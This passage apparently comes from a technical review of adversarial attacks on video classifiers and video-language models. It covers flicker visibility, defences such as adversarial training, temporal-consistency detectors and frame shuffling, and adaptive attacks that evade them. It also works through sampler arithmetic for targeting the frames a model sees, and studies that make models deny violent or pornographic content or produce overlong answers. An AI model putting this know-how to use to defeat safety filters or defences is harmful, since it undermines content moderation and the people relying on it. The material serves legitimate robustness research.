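Here a and b are the average values of the two pictures in a small region, and C is a constant, usually 6.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. If every second frame of a mid-grey video shifts from 128 to 138, the SSIM of the shifted frames is 0.997. The average over all frames is higher, and well above Mu and colleagues' limit of 0.96. Even with a shift of 51 levels, to 179, the SSIM of the shifted frames is 0.946.

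Research on displays offers a better measure. Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues (2025), in *elaTCSF*, start from a formula that an industry standard uses for people's sensitivity to flicker at frequency f:

S(f) = 148.7 · |(1 + 2πifτ)⁻¹⁵ − 0.882 · (1 + 2πif · 1.834τ)⁻¹⁶|, with τ = 0.00267 seconds

The smallest contrast people can see at frequency f is 1/S(f), where contrast is how far the brightness swings above and below its average, divided by that average. The last column of the table shows how strongly Pony and colleagues' roughness measure weights each frequency at 25 frames per second, given as the largest change between successive frames for a steady wave with a swing of 1.

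| Frequency | Sensitivity | Smallest visible contrast | Change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 38 | 2.6% | 0.25 |
| 3.1 Hz | 100 | 1.0% | 0.77 |
| 8 Hz | 172 | 0.6% | 1.69 |
| 12.5 Hz | 149 | 0.7% | 2.00 |

On an ordinary display, brightness is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power of 2.2. The video that alternates between 128 and 138 therefore flickers about 8% above and below its average brightness, at 12.5 Hz. This is more than ten times the smallest visible contrast, although the video's SSIM score indicates almost no change.

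Roughness matches human sensitivity to flicker better, because both rise steeply from 1 to 8 Hz and sensitivity falls only slightly between 8 and 12.5 Hz. At 25 frames per second, penalising roughness should therefore make the flicker less visible, as Pony and colleagues intended. The 8-frame pattern is poorly suited to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because at this frame rate it can contain only flicker at about 3, 6, 9 and 12.5 Hz, where people are quite sensitive.

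Neither roughness nor MAP accounts for the area that flickers. Cai and colleagues measured 16 participants' sensitivity to flicker on discs of different sizes and on a whole television screen. Sensitivity peaked around 8 Hz for every size and was higher for larger areas. A flickering perturbation covers the whole frame, which makes it easiest for viewers to notice.

Thickness and roughness also give the three colours equal weight. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* reports that two people tested with coloured light, using a picture with sharp edges, were most sensitive to green and least to blue. *Temporal sensitivity for achromatic and chromatic flicker across the visual cortex* reports that sensitivity also peaks at different frequencies for changes of colour and changes of brightness. An attacker could therefore make the flicker less visible at the same thickness by moving it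 from green to blue, although the network might then respond less to it.

Flicker can also be unintended. When an image attack is applied to each video frame separately, the perturbation changes from frame to frame, and *IOI* (2024) reports that the result looks suspicious to viewers. The attack in that paper targets software that rates video quality and aims to keep the perturbation consistent over time. In a comparison on 12 videos, slides from the MSU Graphics&Media Lab report a visual quality score of 2.97 for this attack and less than 2.16 for the other attacks, at equal speed and effect on the software.

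The thresholds allow a rough check of the claim that some flicker goes unnoticed. Suppose a single-clip pattern has the average thickness of 1%, the three colour channels change together and the picture is mid-grey. If all the flicker were at one frequency, the brightness would swing by about 7%, far above the threshold at 8 Hz. If it were spread evenly over the 45 frequencies that a 90-frame clip can contain, each would have a contrast of about 1%, close to the threshold. The eye may combine several frequencies, which would make the flicker easier to see, but movement and texture in the video could hide it. A weak, irregular flicker in a busy scene might therefore escape notice, but a universal pattern is 12 to 16 times as strong.

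## Later classifiers, adversarial training and detection

Most of the networks targeted by the attacks described so far date from 2014 to 2020. Many newer video classifiers are transformers, whose attention layers can carry a change in one frame to all the others in a single step. Researchers have tried to protect classifiers by training them on attacked clips, looking for frames that do not fit their neighbours, and shuffling the frames before classification.

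### Newer classifiers under dense attacks

The broadest recent comparison comes from Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *VCR-Bench*, who combined 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences in one open-source test system. They used 100 videos from Kinetics-400, a limit of 8 grey levels for white-box attacks and at most 20 steps for iterative ones. Their main results cover 19 classifiers and average the fooling rate over the attacks. These are seven of the 19:

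| Classifier | How it combines frames | Accuracy on clean clips | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | Transformer with weights that adapt to each time step | 80.0% | 49.5% |
| TSM | Image network that shifts some features to neighbouring frames | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| TSN | Image network on separate frames, then an average | 67.8% | 58.4% |
| Video Swin | Attention within small windows of space and time | 74.8% | 62.0% |
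| TimeSformer | Attention over time and over space in turn | 75.2% | 66.1% |
| UniFormerV2 | Image transformer with added video layers | 86.7% | 68.9% |
| R(2+1)D | Convolution over space, then over time | 47.0% | 76.9% |

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on whether a network uses convolution or attention than on how it combines evidence across frames. The first half of this conclusion fits their data well, since the average fooling rate is 64% for the seven convolutional networks and 66% for the twelve transformers (including hybrids), and each group contains both robust and vulnerable networks.

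The evidence for the second half is weaker, because the classifiers also differ in size, training and input. The closest to a controlled comparison is between TSM and a version with added "non-local" layers, which link all frames much as attention does. The extra layers raised the fooling rate from 54.9% to 64.2%, but with only about 63 correctly classified clips, some of that gap could be chance. Some of the reported accuracies are also not whole percentages, as they should be on a fixed set of 100 videos, so the averages seem to combine runs made under different conditions.

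TAdaFormer's low fooling rate is an average that depends heavily on weak attacks, so it does not show that the classifier withstands strong ones. Across all classifiers without a defence, I-FGSM had an average fooling rate of 93%, while StAdv, which moves pixels instead of adding noise, had a rate of only 10%. The attacks on TAdaFormer also used 18.9 steps on average, close to the white-box limit, so some failed attacks might have succeeded with more steps.

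None of the 14 attacks alters only a few selected frames or adds a flickering colour, so the ranking could be quite different for sparse attacks. TSN, for example, averages the results for separate frames, which limits the effect of altering one frame but not of altering all of them.

### Training on attacked clips

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the network. At each step, an inner attack looks for a perturbation δ that raises the loss J, and the training then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked clip:

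min over θ of [ max over δ of J(F_θ(X + δ), y) ]

The inner attack takes a lot of computation on video because each step needs a gradient for the whole clip. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces it to a single PGD step with a limit of 8 grey levels. To make up for the weaker attack, VFAT-WS, the paper's method, separates each training video into coarse content and fine detail and shifts the detail by several frames relative to the rest. This makes fine detail at exact moments, where perturbations tend to occur, less useful to the network. A stronger alteration also mixes in detail from other videos, and an extra loss term penalises the network for treating the weakly and strongly altered versions differently.

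Wang and colleagues trained networks on UCF101 and HMDB-51. Nine of their tests used attacks absent from training, including Wei and colleagues' 2018 method (which they call SparseAdv) and two "frame saliency" attacks from Inkawhich and colleagues' 2018 study. The table shows accuracy on UCF101. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks, here with a limit of 16 grey levels.

| Network | Training | Clean clips | AutoAttack | SparseAdv | Frame saliency, one-shot |
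|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 51.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 12.2% |
| | PGD, several steps | 42.5% | 24.5% | 29.6% | 35.6% |
| | VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 31.3% | 34.2% | 37.7% |
| Video Swin | Ordinary | 59.9% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| | PGD, several steps | 40.2% | 22.1% | 24.1% | 31.1% |
| | VFAT-WS | 61.7% | 37.3% | 42.8% | 39.0% |

The ordinary Video Swin row shows that SparseAdv, which was designed for recurrent networks, can also defeat a transformer. Its fooling rate was about 91%, assuming that clips the network already misclassified stayed wrong. VFAT-WS reduced this to about 31%, and on 3D ResNet-18 the rate fell from 97% to 23%. Adversarial training thus seems to help against SparseAdv even though the training attack changes every frame. Training 3D ResNet-18 took 40 minutes with VFAT-WS and 102 with several PGD steps.

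Wang and colleagues do not state how many frames SparseAdv changed. The method can also alter every frame, so despite its name, they may not have tested the networks against changes to only a few frames. None of the nine attacks is a flickering attack.

These accuracies should be read with caution. An ordinary accuracy of 51% on UCF101 is low, since Żołna and colleagues' 3D network reached 86% in 2018. After training with several PGD steps, 3D ResNet-18 classified 15.7% of clean HMDB-51 clips correctly, but 26.4% of clips attacked with PGD at a limit of 10 grey levels. An attack should not raise accuracy, so the clean and attacked results may come from different test conditions. Comparing training methods under the same attack is therefore safer than relying on the fooling rates calculated above.

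### A changed frame disagrees with its neighbours

Neighbouring frames of a video usually look alike, so a defender against a sparse attack can use the clean frames next to an altered one to predict what it should contain. Pony and colleagues considered sparsity a disadvantage for an attacker partly for this reason. They argued that an unnatural pattern in a few frames is easier for viewers and detectors to find.

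Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, turned the idea into a detector. It estimates the optical flow from earlier frames to the current one and moves the earlier pixels accordingly to predict the current frame. The predicted frame contains little of a perturbation that exists only in the current frame. The detector runs the network on the predicted and actual frames and compares the outputs. For action recognition, they attacked an LSTM network with Wei and colleagues' method, replaced the whole clip with predicted frames, and measured how much the network's probabilities for all frames changed. Across several video tasks, they report detecting over 95% of adversarial frames.

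Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, used a simpler test that needs no optical flow. They removed the links between time steps from an LSTM network, so that it labelled each frame separately, and counted the frames whose label differs from the labels of both neighbours:

α = (number of such frames) / T

They treated a clip as clean if α was below 0.175, as sparsely attacked if it was between 0.175 and 0.3, and as densely attacked if it was above 0.3. A 40-frame clip therefore needs at least 7 isolated frames to count as attacked, so a one-frame attack, with an α of at most about 0.025, would pass as clean. An attack on the first 8 frames could also pass, because if all 8 receive the same wrong label and the rest the correct one, no frame differs from both neighbours and α is zero.

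The reported accuracy of this detector is poor. Jia and colleagues chose the first threshold using 500 clean and 1,000 attacked clips. The detector found 88% of the attacked clips, and 68% of the clips it flagged had been attacked. These figures imply that it also flagged about 410 of the 500 clean clips. Flagging every clip would have given almost the same precision, 67%. Such a high false-positive rate is hard to reconcile with their plot of 400 other clips, in which the clean and attacked groups separate well.

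For a sparse attack, Jia and colleagues rebuild the altered frames from small patches of the clean frames before them. This raised the LSTM network's accuracy under Wei and colleagues' attack from 31% to 64%. False alarms do little harm because the repair lowered accuracy on clean clips only from 78% to 76%. Against an attack on C3D that perturbed every frame, accuracy stayed at 59% after the repair because the neighbouring patches were perturbed too.

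Another detector, from *PAT* (2021), also uses a minimum count, flagging a video only if at least 3 frames look adversarial, to avoid false alarms from single frames. On a mixture of sparse and dense attacks, the area under its ROC curve was 94.2%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. But an attack on one or two frames can stay below the threshold even if the detector recognises every altered frame.

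### Shuffling the frames

A defender can also disturb the perturbation without first finding it. In their 2021 study of temporal shuffling, Hwang and colleagues divide the clip into short blocks and fill each with consecutive frames that start at a random nearby position. They classify ten such versions and combine the results. The method works because these networks depend mostly on objects and backgrounds, so they still recognise most clean videos after shuffling. The table shows accuracy on clips that every network had originally classified correctly:

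| Network | Clean, shuffled | One frame attacked | One frame attacked, shuffled | Flicker | Flicker, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.4% | 97.7% | 29.3% | 82.8% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 3.3% | 95.4% | 36.1% | 80.4% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 9.9% | 86.5% | 31.9% | 71.2% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% | 73.3% |

Shuffling removed the whole effect of the one-frame attack on I3D because of the model's temporal stride. Vulnerable positions in I3D recur every 4 frames. Hwang and colleagues use blocks of 4 frames and move each block's starting point by 1 to 3 frames, so a frame altered at one vulnerable position can never land on another. Frame 31, the most vulnerable, can only move to position 28 or 32 or disappear from the clip. Position 28 has little weight in the first layer and position 32 has none. For SlowFast, which has the same period, they also kept the shift below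 4.

The defence is much less effective on X3D, where a perturbation still works when it is moved to nearby frames. Hwang and colleagues therefore allowed shifts of up to 16 frames for this network, but the one-frame attack still fooled it on about half of the clips.

### Attackers who know the defence

A white-box attack that ignores a defence is a weak test of it. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker knows both the network f and the defence P and attacks f(P(X)) as a single model. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many random runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it normally but calculate the gradient as if it had left the clip unchanged.

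Hwang and colleagues tested shuffling against EOT, and accuracy stayed at 97.6% on I3D and 94.8% on SlowFast. They suggest that there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover. But with shuffling, accuracy on all four networks was 3.5 to 14.6 percentage points higher against EOT than against plain I-FGSM. An attacker who knows about the shuffling can ignore it and use I-FGSM, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong as I-FGSM. The EOT results therefore overstate how well the defence works.

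A simple way around shuffling is to add the same perturbation to every frame, so that reordering the frames does not change it. Hwang and colleagues had computed such static perturbations in an earlier experiment, with a limit of 4 grey levels. These reduced accuracy without shuffling to between 8.3% on X3D and 27.5% on SlowFast, but they did not report testing them against the defence. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) copies one pattern into every frame in a black-box attack and reports that it withstands shuffling. However, attacks that perturb every frame are not temporally sparse.

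Later results for shuffling are much worse than those in the 2021 study. Jiang and colleagues write that earlier methods for removing perturbations, including shuffling, lose much of their effect against adaptive attacks. In Plinskiy and colleagues' comparison, shuffling raised average accuracy under I-FGSM only from 5.2% to 5.3%. They say they used adaptive attacks wherever the defence allowed it, but do not mark which results are adaptive. They also allowed perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, twice the 2021 study's limit, which could account for part of the difference.

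Perturbations designed to be consistent over time may also survive other temporal defences. The evidence comes from a neighbouring field, where people perturb their own videos to stop others from using them with video generators. In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026), smoothing the video over time erased the protection from perturbations computed by PGD without regard to consistency, but had only a small effect on perturbations built to stay consistent from frame to frame. By contrast, *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack on video foundation models that deliberately makes the features of adjacent frames inconsistent. Detectors like AdvIT look for this kind of inconsistency.

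AdvIT has stronger evidence that it withstands informed attackers. Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed almost the same when the attacker knew the detector. Their attacker tries to fool the network on both the actual and the predicted frame, and averages over 30 random disturbances of the optical flow. In their published objective, however, the perturbation changes only the current frame. The detector builds its prediction from earlier frames, which stay clean, so the attacker can influence the prediction only through the estimated flow. This is a fair test for an attack on one frame. An attacker who alters several consecutive frames could put matching perturbations in the earlier ones, and the predicted frame would then contain some of the perturbation.

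The later tests of shuffling, by Jiang and colleagues and by Plinskiy and colleagues, used attacks that change every frame, so they do not show how well shuffling works against an informed attacker who changes only a few. Hwang and colleagues' own attack for clips with an unknown starting point would be a natural one to test. It alters four frames in every 32, and shuffling could move one of these frames out of a position where I3D is vulnerable and another into such a position.

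## What carries over to video-language models

A video-language model takes a video and a question and answers in ordinary text. It usually joins a visual encoder, which turns frames into vectors (visual tokens), to a large language model, which processes them together with the question. The classifiers in the earlier sections received every frame of a fixed clip and chose from a fixed list of actions. A video-language model does neither, so an attack that changes a few frames can fail in ways that it could not on I3D or an LSTM network. The first attack on video-language models, in 2024, also changed only a few frames, but most later attacks change every frame, partly because the model may never receive the frames that a sparse attack alters.

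### Whether the altered frames reach the model

Each visual token adds to the language model's computation, so a video-language model first samples a small share of the frames. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Binchi Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) lists the frames that the open-weight model Qwen3-VL samples from 150-frame clips lasting about five seconds. At 0.5 or 1 frame per second, it takes frames 0, 50, 99 and 149. At 2 frames per second it takes 10 evenly spaced frames, and at 4 it takes 20.

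Suppose an attacker has altered frames 51 to 80, a fifth of the clip. The table shows the results, with the evenly spaced positions rounded to whole frames. The last column is for an attacker who scattered the 30 altered frames at random instead.

| Frames sampled | Altered frames among them | Altered share of the model's input | Chance of sampling no altered frame, if scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
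| 4 | 0 | 0% | 41% |
| 10 | 1 (frame 66) | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 4 (frames 55, 63, 71 and 78) | 20% | 0.8% |

With 4 sampled frames, the model would receive no altered frames. If the altered stretch began just one frame earlier, it would include frame 50, and the model would receive 1, 2 or 4 altered frames. An attack on a single frame at a random position would reach the model 2.7% of the time with 4 sampled frames and 13% of the time with 20.

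A white-box attacker who knows the sampling rate can avoid this problem by changing exactly the frames that the model will sample. Binchi Zhang and colleagues do this in their attack and note that the model must use the same rate, or it will select unaltered frames. At 2 frames per second, the attack changes 10 frames of a 150-frame clip. By Wei and colleagues' measure, the sparsity would be 93% for the clip and 0% for the model's input. Anyone who claims that an attack changes few frames therefore has to specify whether they are counting frames of the video or of the model's input.

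Such a perturbation depends heavily on the sampling settings. If the attacker prepared it for 10 sampled frames and the model took 20, only frames 0 and 149 would coincide, so 18 of the 20 would be clean. A model that samples fewer frames than the attacker expected may not weaken the attack, since all four frames of the sparsest setting are among the ten. Cutting the last second off the clip would also change which frames are sampled. By the same rule, the model would take eight frames from the remaining 120, and the attacker would have altered only frames 0 and 17 of those eight.

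Some samplers also choose frames based on what the video shows. In *CAVALRY-V*, Jiaming Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that models may sample uniformly, detect scene changes or use a learned measure of importance, so an attack on specific frames may not work on models with different samplers. They did not test this, but the arithmetic above shows how it can happen even between two settings of the same model.

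### From the sampled frames to the answer

A small change may disappear before it reaches the encoder, because ordinary video files are compressed and the software may resize the frames. Binchi Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by storing the altered frames losslessly at the model's input resolution, and did not test whether the perturbation survives compression. At their smallest limit, one grey level, each colour value either stays the same or changes by one step.

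If the encoder processes each frame separately, a change in one frame affects only that frame's features. Qwen3-VL instead processes sampled frames in pairs and produces 448 tokens per pair at the resolution in this study. Ten frames therefore produce 2,240 tokens, and altering one frame can affect a fifth of them because it shares its tokens with a clean neighbour.

Some models next combine the features of several frames to shorten the input. If a model averages the features of m frames and only one of them shifts, by a vector Δ, the average shifts by:

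(z₁ + … + (zₖ + Δ) + … + zₘ)/m − (z₁ + … + zₘ)/m = Δ/m

If the attacker changes one of 10 frames, averaging leaves a tenth of the shift Δ, though Δ may be large. When the attacker changes several frames, the directions of the shifts matter too. If four of 20 frames all shift by the same Δ, the average moves by a fifth of Δ. If the four shifts are equally long but at right angles to one another, the average moves by only a tenth of the length of one shift. An attacker therefore moves the average more by pushing the features of every altered frame in the same direction.

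Attention replaces the fixed share 1/m with a weight that depends on the content and the question. With ten frames, altering one shifts the output by 0.1Δ under averaging. Under attention, the shift is 0.6Δ if the altered frame receives 60% of the weight and 0.01Δ if it receives 1%.

Most of these language models are causal, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A change in one frame can affect the tokens of later frames and the answer, but not those of earlier frames. A recurrent network that runs forward behaves similarly, but in a causal language model the effect does not have to survive a series of memory updates, because the answer can draw on the altered frame's tokens directly.

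A model's answer may also depend little on the video. In CAVALRY-V, Jiaming Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an attacked model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but still correctly explained what a non-Newtonian fluid is. They suggest the model could answer the question about the fluid from knowledge stored in training. An unchanged answer therefore does not always mean the perturbation failed to change the visual features.

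### FMM-Attack and its claim about a fifth of the frames

*FMM-Attack*, from March 2024, presents itself as the first attack on video-language models. It reuses the objective that Wei and colleagues had designed for classifiers, including the ℓ2,1 norm and a temporal mask M, but it needs a new loss because there is no correct label to push down. It uses two:

λ₁‖M·E‖₂,₁ − λ₂·ℓ_video − λ₃·ℓ_LLM

The first loss, ℓ_video, is the average squared difference between the encoder's features for the clean and the attacked video. The second, ℓ_LLM, is the same measure for the language model's last hidden states. Increasing both moves the model's internal representation of the video away from the original, and the attacker does not need to know the right answer. An optical-flow neural network finds the frames with the most movement, which are used to fill in the mask.

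The experiments attacked two models from 2023 with white-box access. Video-ChatGPT uses average pooling to combine frames, while VideoChat uses a small attention network to pass visual features to the language model. GPT-4 rated how closely each answer matched the reference answer. The paper describes a scale from 1 to 5, but some of its averages are below 1, so the ratings must have included zeros. The main results are for perturbations of up to 16 grey levels in every frame:

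| Model and dataset | Clean video | Random noise | Black video | FMM-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT, ActivityNet-200 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Video-ChatGPT, MSVD-QA | 3.12 | 3.08 | 2.12 | 1.84 |
| VideoChat, ActivityNet-200 | 1.79 | 2.06 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| VideoChat, MSVD-QA | 3.20 | 2.78 | 1.60 | 1.42 |

The black video is a control for how well the model can answer from the question alone. In every row, the attack lowered the score slightly more than the black video did. Random noise had much less effect than the attack, so the computed pattern matters.

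The abstract describes an attack on a small fraction of the frames, and the paper's conclusion claims success with fewer than 20% of them changed. The evidence for this claim is in a separate comparison on Video-ChatGPT and ActivityNet-200, where the attack changed consecutive frames, randomly chosen frames or the frames with the most movement. The main results do not support the claim because they come from attacks on all frames. The table shows the comparison's average scores from GPT-4 and, for the frames with the most movement, also from GPT-3.5.

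| Frames changed | Consecutive, GPT-4 | Random, GPT-4 | Most movement, GPT-4 | Most movement, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 3.20 |
| 20% | 1.99 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 2.75 |
| 40% | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 2.62 |
| 60% | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| 80% | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.64 |

The sparsest attack changed 20% of the frames. When those were the frames with the most motion, it achieved 46% of the full attack's reduction in the GPT-4 score and 29% of the reduction in the GPT-3.5 score. The average change over the whole video fell from 8 grey levels to 2, roughly in proportion to the number of frames altered. The sparse attack therefore changed each altered frame about as much as the full attack did, and it lost much of its effect because it altered fewer frames.

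These results give little support to choosing frames by movement. When the attack changed 20% of the frames, the GPT-4 score was 1.54 for frames chosen by movement and 1.58 for random frames. This difference of 0.04 could easily be noise, because the score for chosen frames was higher, at 1.61, when the attack changed 40% of the frames, and changing more frames would be expected to lower it. The CLIP score, which measures similarity in meaning, favours the method more clearly. With one version of CLIP, it was 0.782 for clean videos, 0.781 after an attack on random frames and 0.735 after an attack on the frames with the most movement. But the random attack barely changed the CLIP score, although GPT-4 had rated its answers much lower than the clean ones. The two measures differ too much to establish how well the selection works.

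*FMM-Attack* also tests an attack that alters every frame against a model that samples only some of them. The attack generally became stronger as the model sampled more frames, but it still had a substantial effect when the model sampled only 20% or 40% of them. It was stronger at 20% than at 40%, which the paper attributes to random variation. Unlike in the example with frames 51 to 80, the model had no clean frames to sample.

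The language model also failed in ways that a classifier cannot. Some answers were plausible but wrong, while others were a repeated digit or meaningless words. Attacking the visual features produced more of these garbled answers than attacking the language model's hidden states. Combining the two attacks did the most damage overall. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.20 without an attack, 0.20 with the visual attack alone, 0.10 with the language-model attack alone and 0.02 with both. In the paper's main results, the combined attack with the same weights scores 0.13, so the paper's separate experiments are not fully comparable.

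### Why later attacks change every frame

CAVALRY-V changes every frame by up to 16 grey levels. It uses a generator, a network that computes a perturbation for a new video in one pass. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues trained the generator using one small open model and tested it on others. On MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos lasting from 30 seconds to 6 minutes, the attack lowered the score from 1.45 to 1.25 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 1.59 to 1.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 1.88 to 1.70 for GPT-4.1 mini, reductions of about 10% to 14%. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 22.8%, compares the size of these reductions with those of the best earlier attack and is not a drop in accuracy.

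FeatureFool adds the same pattern to every frame of the video it attacks, because a sampler might skip all the altered frames if there were only a few. Tang and colleagues use a classifier's gradients to extract this pattern from the frame with the most movement in an unrelated video. They tested the attack on VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video with 60 clips showing violence, crime or pornography, and counted it as successful if the model answered that the clip contained no such content. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 and 71% on ShareGPT4Video.

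The results table has no row for unaltered clips, so it does not show how many wrong answers the attack caused. The paper also does not compare FeatureFool with a version that changes only some frames, so its results are consistent with the argument about sampling but do not test it. Copying the pattern also helps after sampling, because it tends to push the features of different frames in similar directions, so averaging removes less of the effect.

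### Does the model filter out frame-specific noise?

*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on how the model processes the frames it has sampled. The paper tests attacks meant to make models give extremely long answers, which delays their next response. On driving videos from the BDD-X dataset, Qwen3-VL normally answered with 2 tokens. Two attacks that lengthen the output of image models, adapted for video, raised this to 2.4 and 5.2 tokens. A patch that replaces the same small square of every frame raised it to 395, with answers capped at 512.

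VidDoS attributes the failure of the adapted attacks to sampling and pooling, which it compares to a filter that removes noise specific to individual frames. This explanation is consistent with how averaging works, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because the patch differs from the adapted attacks in size, strength and training objective as well as in using the same pattern throughout. The adapted attacks also altered all the sampled frames, so their failure does not show what happens when only one frame is changed.

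One of the study's controls suggests another explanation. When the patch added a limited amount of noise to the picture instead of replacing it, Qwen3-VL answered with only 2 tokens. The same pattern appeared in every frame, so differences between frames cannot explain this failure. Noise of this size may have been too weak for this goal.

Surprisingly, the patch produced more tokens when the model saw fewer frames, with 371 tokens for 8 sampled frames and 173 for 16. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the patch when it has less other information. This is plausible, but separate tables in the paper list 173, 395 and 487 tokens for Qwen3-VL on the same dataset. Because results vary so much between experiments, one comparison of 8 and 16 frames is weak evidence of how a model combines frames.

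The delay is also larger than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives an increase of more than 15 times, but in the results the response time rises from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, an increase of about 15 seconds, or about 97 times. The patch generalized mainly to videos of the kind it was trained on. With a patch trained on driving scenes and tested on general questions, one model's answers averaged 63 tokens, far below the 512-token limit that the patch reached on its own dataset.

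### Making the model give a chosen answer

Binchi Zhang and colleagues set a harder goal for their white-box attack, TokRA, which changes a source video so that Qwen3-VL describes a different target video. The attacker compares the visual tokens of the two videos position by position and changes the source to make its tokens more like the target's. An attack counts as a complete success only if the model names the target content, confirms that it is present and denies that the source content is present.

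With changes limited to one grey level per pixel, the attack succeeded completely on 35.9% of 128 video pairs, and the model at least confirmed the target on 70.3%. Raising the limit to two levels increased complete success to 63.3%. These changes are very small, but the attacker knew the model's exact settings and altered every frame the model sampled. Another language model judged the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

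When attempts failed, the model's answers often mixed the two videos, which a classifier's single label would not show. In one case, the model described someone peeling a cylindrical object, as in the target, but placed the person outdoors in a scene from the source film. When asked about the main object, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither video.

A second attack in the same study gives indirect evidence about clean frames. It optimises the pixels so that the model produces a chosen word, without trying to match the target's visual tokens. At a limit of two grey levels, the results depended on how many frames the model sampled:

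| Frames sampled | TokRA, complete success | Chosen-word attack, complete success | Chosen-word attack, source denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.5 per second) | 57.8% | 17.2% | 51.6% |
| 4 (1 per second) | 55.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 63.3% | 6.3% | 28.9% |
| 20 | 60.9% | 6.3% | 20.3% |

Both attacks altered all the sampled frames. TokRA worked about equally well with any number of frames, but the chosen-word attack hid the source less often as the number grew. Binchi Zhang and colleagues suggest that every additional frame gives the model more evidence of the original content. If so, completely clean frames should be a greater obstacle still, and it would be especially hard to make the model deny what they show by altering only a few others. The two settings with 4 frames use the same frames, yet their rates for denying the source differ by 11 percentage points, so small differences in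 this table are not informative. The fall in that rate from 4 to 20 frames is larger than 11 points.

### Selected frames in driving videos

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes a recent attack that still selects frames. For each driving video, the attack used the 60 frames that best matched a set of captions. It first changed regions with detected objects by up to 32 grey levels, then targeted moving regions to make neighbouring frames less consistent. The researchers computed the changes on other models and tested them on three video-language models without access to those models' gradients.

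On 800 videos from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, the first stage alone succeeded on 32.6% for Video-LLaVA and 45% for Qwen2.5-VL. Adding the second stage raised these rates to 71% and 84.2%. For Dolphins, a model trained on driving scenes, the second stage made almost no difference, with rates of 46.9% and 46.2%.

These percentages measure how often an attack changes the wording of a description, not how often it makes the description wrong. An attack counts as successful if the descriptions before and after it have a word overlap below 0.5, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by the total number of distinct words across both. Two descriptions with the same number of distinct words fall below this threshold if they share less than two thirds of them. "A car stops at a red light" and "the vehicle halts at the traffic signal" share only the word "at", so changing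 one to the other would count as a successful attack, even though both could correctly describe the same scene.

The study also provides little evidence about how sparse an attack can be. Interpreting its rates would require knowing how many of the 60 altered frames each model sampled. Scenes in a second dataset, nuScenes, have only about 40 frames each, so a selection of 60 could cover all of them. The study varies the limit and the number of steps, but not how the frames are selected. A comparison with 60 random frames would show whether the captions help.

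### The same word for different results

The six studies all report successful attacks, but they gave the attackers different access and counted different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Access | Frames changed | What the attack had to achieve | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FMM-Attack* | White-box | 20% to 100% | A worse answer | Score from 2.10 to 1.54 with 20%, and to 0.88 with all |
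| Zhang and colleagues, CAVALRY-V | Black-box | All | A lower benchmark score | Qwen2.5-VL from 1.45 to 1.25 |
| Tang and colleagues, FeatureFool | Black-box | All | A wrong "no" about harmful content | 71% and 76% of clips |
| Tang and colleagues, VidDoS | White-box | All | An overlong answer | Qwen3-VL from 2 to 395 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues, TokRA | White-box | All sampled frames | A chosen answer and denial of the original content | 35.9% with one grey level |
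| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | Black-box | 60 per video | A description in different words | 46% to 84% on BDD100K |

The goals differ in difficulty. Garbled text would count as a success for FMM-Attack but as a failure for TokRA. An overlong answer might still begin with the correct information, while a wrong "no" can be a single token. TokRA's 35.9% is arguably stronger than the driving study's 84%, because it requires three consistent answers about content that the attacker chose. But the driving study did not use the target's gradients, so the two rates measure different abilities.

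Only FMM-Attack varied the share of altered frames while keeping the model, dataset and measures the same. It tested a model from 2023 and never altered fewer than 20% of the frames, so this group of studies includes no one-frame result like those for I3D or SlowFast.

### What transfers from the classifiers

Video-language models also use frames unevenly, and the effect can be more extreme than in action recognition models. In I3D, temporal stride and uneven filter weights gave some input frames more influence than others, and one frame in 32 had none. When Qwen3-VL's sampler runs at 2 frames per second, 140 of 150 frames have no influence. In both cases, an attacker who knows the settings can work out which frame positions matter without looking at the video.

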